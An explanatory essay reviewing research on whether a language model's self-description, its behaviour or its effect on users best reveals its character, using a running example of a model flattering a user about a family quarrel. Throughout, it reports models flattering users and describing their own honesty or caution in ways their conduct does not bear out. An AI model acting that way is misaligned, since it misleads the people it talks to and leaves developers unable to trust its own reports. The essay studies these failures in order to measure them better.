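# Judging an AI model's character by its effects on the people it talks to

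## What a model says, what it does and what it brings about

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes replies to what people type. Its character is its lasting tendencies in how it treats the people it talks to, such as how truthful, warm or ready to flatter it is. Companies try to shape these tendencies through what the industry calls character training. TIME (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to follow principles such as "be empathetic" and "be rationally optimistic", while Anthropic has written an 80-page constitution on the kind of agent it wants Claude to be. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on refining models after their initial training, describes character training as familiar methods applied to a narrower target, the language and manner of the replies. It adds that the public literature had hardly explored the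 subject as of mid-2026.

Some writers use "character" in a wider sense. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* defines it as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes how an agent handles ethically significant situations, and links it to stakes as large as the concentration of power and the risk of an AI takeover. How a model treats the person it is talking to is a smaller matter, but it is the part of character that ordinary users encounter, and anyone who trains for it needs a way to check whether the training worked.

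A model could plausibly call itself honest, since *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists "honest, thoughtful", "truthful" and "non-deceptive" among the characteristics of language models. Suppose a user, Maria, tells such a model about a quarrel with her sister and asks who was in the right. The model replies that Maria showed remarkable patience and that her sister owes her an apology. Maria leaves the conversation more certain that she was right than if she had spent those ten minutes doing something else.

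The episode contains three kinds of evidence about the model's character: its self-description when asked about its traits, its observed behaviour in conversation (the flattery), and its effect on the user (Maria's new certainty). The self-description suggests that the model is honest, while the other two suggest that it isn't.

### Behaviour is not yet an effect

A test of a model's behaviour is easily mistaken for a test of its effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard suite of tests, that measures behaviour which earlier research or expert judgement links to harm or benefit. The researchers put ten models through 48,540 conversations of six turns each, in which one language model played a teenage or adult user and another judged the transcript. The models avoided excessive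 praise in only 36.7% of cases, but no person took part in the conversations, so the results can't show how the praise would affect anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat tying the measured behaviour to validated human outcomes as the eventual goal.

An effect is harder to measure because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Maria might have grown surer just by writing the quarrel down, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute that change to the model. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) therefore includes the comparison in its definition of the "residual human state", which is the state a person carries forward after a history of interacting with AI, relative to some relevant alternative history. The alternative may be an hour without AI or an hour with a differently designed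 one, and the size of the effect depends on which the researcher picks.

They also distinguish this state from what the person achieves while the model is still helping. In a classroom experiment that they re-examine, an AI tutor substantially raised students' practice scores, but there was no detectable corresponding gain in the exam the students then took unaided. Someone who judged the tutor by the practice sessions would have misjudged its lasting effect.

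### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have mostly assessed human personality by asking people about themselves. A self-report inventory is a questionnaire on which a person rates statements such as "I get nervous easily", usually on a five-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. The standard traits are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Giving such an inventory to a language model costs almost nothing, which is a large part of the appeal.

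Whether the resulting score means anything depends on two properties. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it. If a model rates its own honesty at 5 on Monday and at 2 on Tuesday, with no change to the model in between, the rating is of little use. Validity is how far a measure captures what its makers want to capture, and it comes in several kinds:

- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait. Two honesty questionnaires should rank a group of models in much the same order.
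- Discriminant validity is the absence of agreement where none belongs. An honesty score that rises and falls with extraversion probably reflects a general habit of giving favourable answers.
- Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard, for instance how many false statements the model makes in real tasks.
- Predictive validity is criterion validity where the standard lies in the future, so that today's score has to forecast later conduct.

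Researchers have applied these checks to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests convergent and discriminant validity by correlating the models' self-report scores with their scores on a 44-item Big Five inventory. It then tests predictive validity by correlating the self-report scores with ratings of 2,500 of the models' responses, and reports a gap between self-report and behaviour.

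*MindShift* (2025) is more favourable to questionnaires, concluding that the MMPI, a long clinical inventory, is a valid tool for assessing language models. When its researchers biased a model towards or away from a trait, the model's score moved in the expected direction. The inventory's built-in consistency checks also identified the models whose answers shouldn't be trusted. These results are evidence that the questionnaire registers the persona a model has taken on, but they leave open the criterion question of whether that persona would govern the reply to Maria.

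Tests of behaviour have to meet the same standards, and often nobody checks that they do. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% had no definition of what they were meant to measure, and only 16.0% included any statistical testing of the benchmark itself. Measures of effects have to meet these standards too. If Maria's certainty about the quarrel drifts from hour to hour for no particular reason, we can learn little about the model by measuring her certainty once after the conversation.

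### Affective presence: a trait that shows in other people

Psychology has a precedent for counting what happens in Maria as part of the model's character. In *The way you make me feel*, Eisenkraft and Elfenbein (2010) proposed that people differ consistently in the emotions they bring out in others, and called this trait affective presence.

Their evidence came from 48 work groups in a business school. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotions by the roomful*, an entire first-year class of 239 students took a personality test and was randomly assigned to groups, most of them with five members. Group members then took the same classes, did their projects together and often socialised. After a month, every student rated the feelings they had around each teammate. Scientific American's *The Me Effect* lists the eight feelings as angry, bored, calm, enthusiastic, happy,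 relaxed, sad and stressed.

Because every member rated every other, a statistical method called the social relations model can separate three sources of variation in the ratings. If Tom reports stress around everybody, that reflects his own disposition, which psychologists call trait affect. If everybody reports stress around Nora, that is her affective presence. If only Tom finds Nora stressful, the feeling is specific to that pair.

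After controlling for emotional contagion, in which a person passes on their own mood, Eisenkraft and Elfenbein found that trait affect explained 31% of the variance in positive feelings and affective presence explained 10%. For negative feelings, trait affect explained 19% and affective presence 23%, so a student's teammates accounted for at least as much of the variance as the student's own temperament did. Together, the two factors explained less than half of the variance in either kind of feeling. The same analysis, with a model in Nora's place and many users in place of the teammates, would separate the model's share of an effect from the user's.

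Measuring someone's effect on others is different from asking observers to describe that person. In *Leader Affective Presence and Innovation in Teams*, Madrid, Totterdell and colleagues (2016) asked employees to what extent interacting with their team leader "usually make[s] you feel" happy, enthusiastic, inspired, stressed, tense or worried. In a second study they also asked about the leader's conduct, such as whether the leader "says exactly what he or she means". The answers about conduct describe the leader, while the answers about feelings describe the employees, and the leader's trait consists in the agreement among those reports of feelings. Similarly, asking Maria "was the model honest with you?" would measure the model's perceived personality, the traits that users ascribe to it. She could sincerely answer yes, but the model's effect on her is how sure she now is about the quarrel,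 compared with people who had a different conversation.

There is reason to expect a person or model with such a trait to describe it badly. According to unpublished research by Eisenkraft, reported in Scientific American, most people do not know their own affective presence, since they never see what a room is like without them. A language model filling in an inventory is normally in a worse position, because it has no record of what its users believed a week later.

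Scientific American quotes two other researchers who raised doubts about the finding in humans. Paul Spector pointed out that teammates share experiences, so a good grade on a project one member led might affect everyone's feelings about that member. John Schaubroeck wanted proof that the effect lasts for years. *Why Do You Make Us Feel Good?* (Berrios, Totterdell and Niven, 2013) partly addresses Spector's concern with a speed-dating experiment. Forty students each had six or seven four-minute dates and rated their feelings straight after each one, so there was no month of shared history to influence the ratings. Affective presence explained 15% of the variance in positive feelings but less than 1% in negative ones.

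The positive half of the 2010 result therefore held up in a very different setting, but the more striking negative half did not. Extraversion went with unpleasant effects in the work groups but with pleasant ones on the dates. The samples are small, and people rarely reported feeling stressed in a bar where they had come to enjoy themselves, so I would not read too much into any single percentage. But when an effect depends this much on the occasion, any description of it has to name the occasion, and the same must hold for the effects of a model that some people use for homework and others for consolation.

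A deeper objection is to calling affective presence a trait. *Leader Affective Presence and Feedback in Teams* (2020) argues that traits are tendencies in a person's own thinking, feeling and behaviour, and that affective presence is what those tendencies lead to in others. In its sample of 26 leaders and 143 team members, leaders who compared their team members with one another tended to leave them anxious, worried and tense. As the study notes, a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether the comparisons or the feelings came first. If the objection is right, an effect on others is evidence about character rather than part of it, and someone still has to work out which behaviour produced the effect.

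### Traits as patterns of behaviour

For language models the most careful definition of a trait stays with behaviour. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, set out to describe models in everyday words such as "truthful" or "sycophantic" without implying anything about an inner life. Sycophancy here means affirming or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's conduct warrant. They start from pairs of a context *c* (what the model receives) and a response *r* (what it writes back). A character trait measure is a function *m* that turns a collection of such pairs into a score:

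$$m(\langle (c_0, r_0), \ldots, (c_n, r_n) \rangle) = s$$

The trait is the score *s*, and a character is a list of such scores. For truthfulness, *m* could be the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully.

A model that answers at random will sometimes score well by luck, so the definition must also measure consistency. Ward and colleagues use the mean squared deviation from *s*, which is smaller when the model shows the trait more consistently. Suppose *m* is the percentage of replies that flatter, and a tester draws two batches of conversations from each of two models. The first model scores 70 on both batches, and the second scores 40 and 100. Both average 70, but the mean squared deviation from 70 is 0 for the first and 900 for the second, so only the first has flattery as a settled trait.

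Traits can also shift within a conversation. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if its distribution does not depend on what came before, and reflective if the model mirrors its own earlier behaviour. They opened conversations with ten question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 was less consistently truthful after untruthful openings, and after longer runs of untruthful answers it began to mirror them. Its harmfulness on another set of questions stayed roughly stationary. These were multiple-choice tests, which are quite different from a conversation about a quarrel, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other models or settings.

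This definition includes Maria only through what she types. If the flattery makes her bolder in her next message, that message becomes part of a later context. Her beliefs the following morning appear in no context or response, so no function of this kind can measure them.

### What each side expects to gain

Several recent proposals would put that missing part at the centre. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) contrast the usual question of what a system can do with the question "what does interacting with this system do to the user?" They define psychological competence as a system's capacity to support a user's reasoning, emotional stability and independent decisions in a way that suits the user and the occasion. They divide it into five domains: sensitivity to context, emotional responsiveness, social cognition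 (the signals that invite trust or deference), influence on behaviour, and sensitivity to age and vulnerability. In one of their examples, which resembles Maria's case, an overly affirming reply about a conflict makes a one-sided reading of events feel more certain.

Economides and colleagues hope that developers could use such assessments before release, that hospitals and schools could use them when choosing a system, and that regulators could write them into safety expectations. The paper is conceptual and contains no data. For practical reasons, it relies on test scenarios, expert ratings and AI judges, which all assess the interaction and not the person afterwards. They accept that only studies with human participants can show the real effects.

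Advocates of an empirical science of AI character would let research on wellbeing guide training. Psychologists have validated questionnaires for autonomy, purpose, hope and similar constructs. The advocates would pair each construct with a visible sign in a model's behaviour, grade training material by those signs, and then follow users over time to see whether they fare better. Nobody seems to have run that last test yet.

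Self-description and behavioural tests have practical advantages over studies of effects. A self-report inventory takes minutes, and a tester can repeat it thousands of times on an unreleased model without exposing anyone to harm. Behavioural tests require more resources but still need no human subjects, and they show the conduct itself, which a developer can try to correct. Studies of effects need people, time and a comparison group, and their results depend on who the people are, since a reply that wins one person over may strike another as grovelling.

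The argument against relying on a model's self-description is that training can change it directly. If a developer rewards a model for calling itself honest, the model will learn to do so, whatever it goes on to do with Maria. Effects on people are much harder to produce by wording alone, but they are also further removed from the model, and models with different characters can produce the same effect. For example, a truthful model that tells Maria she was right, because she was, will also leave her more certain of it.

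Both camps can agree that a model's effects matter to the people it talks to, but they disagree about whether those effects are better evidence of its character than its own account of itself. The fairest test is which of the two better predicts how the model will treat the next person who tells it about a quarrel.

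## Testing whether a model's self-description predicts anything

A developer who wants to know how a model will treat Maria could start with the easiest method, which is to ask the model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) explains that psychologists trust this method in people because long-running studies have linked Big Five scores to death, divorce and occupational success. No such record exists for language models, but researchers keep giving them human questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested a set of models with Russian-language personality inventories, along with questionnaires that doctors use to detect anxiety and depression.

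A fair test has three steps. The tester first gives the questionnaire many times to see whether the score is stable, and then checks whether the answers agree with one another. If the score passes both checks, the tester compares it with the model's behaviour or with the impressions of people who have talked to it. Models can do well on the first two steps and still fail the third.

### Repeating the questionnaire

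Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a single answer means little. Juan Manuel Contreras, the independent researcher behind *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore put each of 300 statements to every model 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Contreras then compared the models' trait scores from one half of the runs with those from the other half. The correlation was at least .965 for every trait. (A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, 0 means that it doesn't help at all, and a negative value means that high scores on one go with low scores on the other.)

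Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, however, found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that reordering the questions was enough to change models' answers. They gave open-source models the same questions in 250 different orders, with randomness in their word choice switched off. Larger models were steadier, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it less consistent. They also adapted items written for humans to suit language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but answers to the new items were no more stable.

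These results are compatible. Tosato and colleagues asked their questions one after another in the same conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones, while Contreras presented each statement in a separate conversation. Averaging also reduces noise. If a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 30 independent answers has a standard deviation of about 0.3/√30, or 0.05.

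Contreras's scores are therefore very stable within one wording and format, but much less stable across formats. Sixty of the 300 items were short scenarios with four possible replies, meant to measure the same tendencies as the 240 ordinary rating items. The models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items (the mean correlation was −.067), so the score depends on the questionnaire's format as well as on the model.

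### Checking the answers against each other

Some statements in an inventory are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them counts against the trait. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces an answer *s* to a reverse-keyed statement with 6 − *s*, so a consistent person gets similar scores on both kinds of statement.

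A respondent who agrees with everything fails this check. Psychologists call the habit acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that puts its effect in human surveys at around 10%. Sühr and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), measured it in models as a difference between two averages:

$$\text{agree bias} = \bar{s}_{\text{normal}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reversed}}$$

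Agree bias is the average score on the normal statements minus the average on the reversed ones, after the reversed answers have been converted. A program that always ticked 5 would get 5 on the normal statements and 1 on the reversed ones, for an agree bias of 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, far higher than the human sample would suggest, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of the people. These models are old, but any model that tends to agree will score high on a trait if the inventory has more normal than reversed statements for it, whether or not the model has that trait.

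Acquiescence also distorts Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one statement about a trait also score high on the others. If all the statements point the same way, models that differ only in how readily they agree will produce a very high alpha. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites Sühr and colleagues for this warning. Contreras reversed about half of the rating items, and in the final questionnaire the gap between normal and reversed statements was at most 0.22 points. This check is weak for two of the scales, which kept few reversed items.

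Factor analysis can test whether the statements meant to measure one trait belong together, by looking for groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together. In people, answers to Big Five inventories form roughly the five expected groups. Contreras's review of earlier work describes studies in which language models' answers did not, even where alpha was acceptable. When the statements for a trait don't move together, their average is hard to interpret as a measure of that trait.

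The problem might be the traits rather than the models. "Love surprise parties" is a reasonable item for measuring extraversion in humans, but it's odd to ask a chatbot that manages projects about it. Contreras therefore wrote statements about things language models are known to do, such as flattering, hedging and refusing harmless requests, and grouped them by how the models answered. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

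A hundred of the 240 rating items fell into five groups:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original, confident and opinionated replies
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for

Alpha was at least .930 for each group, and nearly the same groups appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the runs separately. By standard measures, five factors fit the data poorly, which is common for broad traits of this kind. Still, anyone judging the questionnaire by its reliability and replication would have called it a success.

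### Comparing self-description with behaviour

To compare the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, Contreras used 20 everyday requests, four for each trait. Each request gave a model the chance to show the trait without requiring it to. For example, a model asked for restaurant recommendations can express a strong opinion. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

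If self-description predicts how a model comes across, models that call themselves guarded should also strike readers as guarded. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but readers rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and readers rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

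The human raters' scores agreed with those of the LLM judges at an average of .51, so both were detecting real differences in the replies. Human ratings of verbosity also tracked the word count of a model's replies (.44), whereas the model's self-reported verbosity hardly predicted it (.12).

A low correlation can nevertheless have an innocent cause. If the ratings are noisy, even a perfect self-description will correlate poorly with them. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

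$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the questionnaire and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the criterion, the human ratings. To estimate $r_{yy}$, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves, checked how well the halves agreed, and adjusted the result because half the ratings are noisier than the full set.

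For verbosity, the reliability of the ratings ($r_{yy}$) was .31. The questionnaire's reliability was close to 1, so a rough calculation can ignore it. The highest correlation one could expect to observe is then √.31, or about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of about .71. On this estimate, the models describe their own wordiness fairly well, and noise in the ratings makes the observed correlation much lower than the true one.

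The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The confidence interval for the observed correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70, and dividing by .56 widens the interval by the same factor as it raises the estimate. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of .40 with reasonable confidence.

The correction changes little for the other four traits. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings (.62), which puts the ceiling at about .79. The correction moves its correlation from −.14 to −.18. The corrected values for responsiveness, deference and boldness lie between −.18 and .26.

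Contreras suggests why models describe their verbosity more accurately than their guardedness. People describe themselves most accurately on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame, and wordiness is such a trait. Caution is also easy to see, but developers reward it, so models may have learned to call themselves cautious whether or not they are. If that is right, self-descriptions probably predict honesty and flattery poorly too, because the pressure to give the approved answer is even stronger there.

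The study tested only 25 models, several of them from the same developer, and its 20 requests cover a small part of what people ask. A questionnaire may also put a model into a "survey-taking" role that it drops in ordinary conversation. That would explain why the questionnaire failed, but it wouldn't make the method more useful to a developer who wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

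### When another model does the rating

Human raters are expensive, and many evaluations use only LLM judges. Contreras's results for responsiveness show how this could mislead a developer. Self-report correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings of the same models, even though the judges and the humans agreed with each other at .59. A developer using only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire was valid for this trait.

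Self-report can match the judges' ratings, and the judges' ratings can match the humans', even when self-report hardly matches the humans' ratings. This may happen because a judge's rating reflects both what human readers notice in the reply and an idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which language models share because developers train them in similar ways. A model's self-description might match the judge's rating only because both reflect that shared idea.

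Contreras tested the simplest alternative, that self-report, judges' ratings and human ratings all reflect a single underlying quality. If they did, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the self-report–judge correlation (.53) and the judge–human correlation (.59), or about .31. The observed correlation is lower, at .18, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The evidence that .53 and .18 differ is a single test with a p-value of .042, which Contreras did not correct for having examined several traits. Averaged over all five traits, self-report correlated with the judges' ratings at only .13. The result is therefore a reason for caution about one trait, but it doesn't prove that judges generally favor models' self-descriptions over human ratings.

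The warning still matters because the usual safeguards would not catch the problem. The association remained after Contreras adjusted for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks. Using several judges helps only with errors they don't all share, because judges with the same bias will agree on the wrong answer.

### Comparing self-description with users' impressions

Contreras's raters read isolated replies, whereas Maria would have a conversation. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots' self-descriptions with the impressions of people who had used them. They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by writing a personality into each one's instructions. Each chatbot was high or low on one Big Five trait. For example, a prompt might describe the chatbot as "extremely" energetic and add four similar adjectives for the same trait. Each chatbot also had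 one of five jobs: interviewing a job applicant, advising on crises at work in public service, giving emotional support, planning a trip or teaching a topic.

The chatbots filled in three standard Big Five inventories. Five hundred people then each talked to one chatbot, rated its personality on a 15-item inventory and completed a questionnaire about their experience. Each session took 10 to 15 minutes.

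The three inventories agreed closely with one another, with average correlations of .85 or more. They correlated much more weakly with the users' ratings, at .20 for extraversion, .23 for openness, .25 for conscientiousness and .33 for neuroticism, though the correlation for agreeableness was .58. Among the job interviewers, chatbots instructed to be extraverted rated their own extraversion at 4.86 out of 5, and those given the opposite instructions rated theirs at 1.32. Users rated them 3.70 and 3.40. For agreeableness, the users' ratings were 4.20 and 1.57, a difference about as large as the one in the chatbots' self-ratings.

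Self-description predicted the quality of the conversation even less well. Its correlation with the users' experience never exceeded .19 for any trait in any job. The users' own ratings of the chatbot's personality correlated much more strongly with their experience, reaching .76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because each user rated both the personality and the experience in one sitting, and a user who enjoyed the conversation would probably rate both generously.

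Zou and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's self-report is a poor guide to its personality as users perceive it. The correlation between the two averaged .32 over the five traits in their study. But they also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which people's ratings of themselves correlated with other people's ratings of them at an average of only .36. By this standard, the chatbots' self-descriptions were about as good as people's, and considerably better on agreeableness. Anyone who rejects personality inventories for chatbots because of these correlations would have to doubt them for people too.

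The users' ratings are also noisy, so Spearman's correction applies to them too. Zou and colleagues averaged the ratings of chatbots with the same personality setting to reduce the noise, but it is unclear how much remains. If the ratings' reliability were as low as the .31 that Contreras found for verbosity, an observed correlation of .25 would correspond to a true correlation of about .45.

The other complication is that Zou and colleagues had given the chatbots their personalities in the prompt. A chatbot whose prompt describes it as extremely energetic can tick "full of energy" by repeating the prompt, without any insight into its own behaviour. This explains the high agreement between the three inventories, since the chatbots drew on the same few adjectives to answer all of them. It also means that the study doesn't test whether a model can report tendencies it acquired in training,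 which is what a developer would want to know about the model that talks to Maria.

On balance, the prompts should have made the test easier to pass. The instructions were extreme, and the chatbot was given them both when it filled in the inventory and when it talked to the user, so one would expect a close match. Instead, the match depended heavily on the trait and the job. The correlation for conscientiousness was .47 in public service and −.03 in emotional support. The result is less dramatic given the human benchmark of .36, but a developer still couldn't rely on self-description as a measure.

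### Matching the questions to the behaviour

Users' impressions are a demanding test of a model's self-description because they depend on the user as well as the chatbot. Several groups have instead given models tasks with a definite outcome.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' self-reported traits with their behavior on tasks from experimental psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Across 12 models, about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. That is more than chance would normally produce, but only 52% of the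 significant links ran in the direction found in human studies, and chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better. The best of them, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, matched the human direction in 82% of cases.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. In a separate comparison of six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, the variability of their Big Five answers fell by 40%. These steadier self-descriptions still failed to predict conduct, which is a good reason not to treat the reliability of a self-report as evidence of its validity.

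A defender of inventories could object that the tasks have little to do with the questions. Even in people, agreeableness is only loosely related to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, dealt with this by deriving the tasks from the questions. They took items from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote each as a statement about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people do so. They then generated dilemmas from 155 such statements. In each dilemma, a user asks for advice, and one option fits the statement while the other contradicts it. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 were kept.

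All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most of them then recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

The figure of "more than half" does not necessarily show that the models were unusually impulsive, because Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which human annotators were divided for this comparison, and the rate was only slightly above 50%. They also told the models to commit to one option, when a model might otherwise have hedged. It matters more that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive recommendations. A developer choosing the less impulsive of two models could not have relied on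 those ratings, even though the questions and the dilemmas had the same content.

Yang and colleagues addressed the objection by making sure that their tasks measured the right traits in people. They tried out decision tasks on human volunteers and kept only the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports (between .21 and .54). This selection favours self-report, since it discards any task on which people's decisions don't match what they say about themselves. Fourteen models then completed the inventory and the tasks. Yang and colleagues measured the gap as the average squared difference between self-reported and decision-based scores over the five traits. People had a gap of 0.445. Among the Qwen3 models, the gap grew with size, from 0.234 in a model with 8 billion parameters to 1.541 in one with 235 billion.

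The smallest Qwen3 model had a gap of only 0.189 between its self-ratings and its decisions, well below the human figure. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because both stayed near the middle of the scale, which left little room for a gap. A small gap suggests self-knowledge only in a model that has distinct traits.

Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour by having the model, before each decision, state its traits, identify which ones the situation called for and work out how to act accordingly. This helped in 12 of the 13 models with paired results. A self-description can apparently guide a model's behaviour when the model has just written it down, and that possibility matters for the best evidence in favour of self-report.

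### Asking about a specific intention

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of self-report in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Several of them had worked on *The Personality Illusion*. They argue that earlier studies asked the wrong questions. The Big Five traits describe people across all situations, so they predict any particular act badly. Even in humans, the correlation rarely exceeds .20. Psychologists using the theory of planned behaviour instead ask about the intention to do one specific thing, and in humans such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. One such item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

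Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both types of questions and four tasks much like those in the earlier study. They ran each model under about 54 conditions, which differed in the randomness setting, the standing instructions and the policy that the questionnaire described (for example, judging independently or deferring when unsure). Then they checked whether each model showed more of a behaviour in the conditions where it stated a stronger intention to behave that way.

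When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged .40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, which is within the human range. Including implicit bias lowered the average to .25. Answers to the Big Five items correlated at no more than .07 with behavior on any of the three tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a failed Big Five test does not show that models can't report anything about themselves.

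But a model that has just stated an intention can read it in the conversation and act on it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour in both arrangements. The last column shows how consistent the behaviour was between the two.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
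|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, self-reports correlated with behaviour at .47 when the questionnaire and the dilemma were in the same conversation, but the correlation vanished when they were in separate ones. The self-reports were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (.59), but the behaviour was not. A model that had just answered questions about independent judgement or deference carried the idea over into the dilemma, and it behaved differently without the questionnaire in view. The .47 correlation had therefore measured the questionnaire's influence on the model. Maria's model will not have filled in a questionnaire just before she describes the quarrel, so the result from separate conversations applies to her.

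The correlation between self-report and behavior holds up most clearly for implicit bias, but it is negative. The more firmly a model stated the intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Stereotyped associations seem to come from training and hardly change with the conversation, which would explain why their correlation with self-report is stable too. The self-report does predict behavior here, but a developer who took it at face value would choose settings that make the model's sorting more stereotyped.

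For honesty, the correlation between self-report and behavior in separate conversations was .53, which is higher than most personality measures achieve in people and the best result for self-report in any of these studies. The task measured the model's confidence in its answers to factual questions and whether it adjusted that confidence on review. This kind of honesty is useful, but it is different from telling Maria that her sister had a point.

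Pooled over the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate. The large Qwen model's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

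Unlike the other studies' correlations, these compare conditions within a single model, while a developer or a buyer usually wants to compare models. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can help there too, because differences between models' self-reports were associated with differences in behaviour in their data. Contreras compared models directly, using more general questions, and found almost no relationship between self-reports and behaviour. Nobody has yet settled the matter by asking many models about their specific intentions and checking the answers against behaviour in separate conversations.

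### What the favourable studies used as their standard

Some researchers have concluded that ordinary personality tests are valid for language models, and their results are sound within the limits of what they tested. The best known of these studies is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García and colleagues. They gave 18 models a standard personality test and found good reliability and validity in the larger models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. According to Contreras's review, the best models' scores correlated at about .80 to .90 with established benchmarks for the same traits. Serapio-García and colleagues also used 104 adjectives to set a model's personality at nine levels, and both the test scores and the social media posts that the models wrote under the same instructions changed accordingly.

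*MindShift* similarly checked MMPI results against the personas its researchers had assigned. In large instruction-tuned models, scores on the matching scale moved in the right direction in 98 to 100% of cases for strong descriptions of a trait, and in 95 to 97% for descriptions of its opposite. Alpha was about .8, similar to the value in people. Falcon-7B Instruct failed the consistency checks because it answered "true" to 96% of the statements.

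In both studies, the prompt specified the model's personality, so the researchers already knew what the test should find. As with the 500 chatbots, this leaves open whether an inventory can detect a tendency that nobody has described to the model. The social media posts are the closest to an independent check, since writing a post is behaviour. But the adjectives in the prompt shaped both the posts and the test answers, so the two would match even if the model had no lasting personality of its own.

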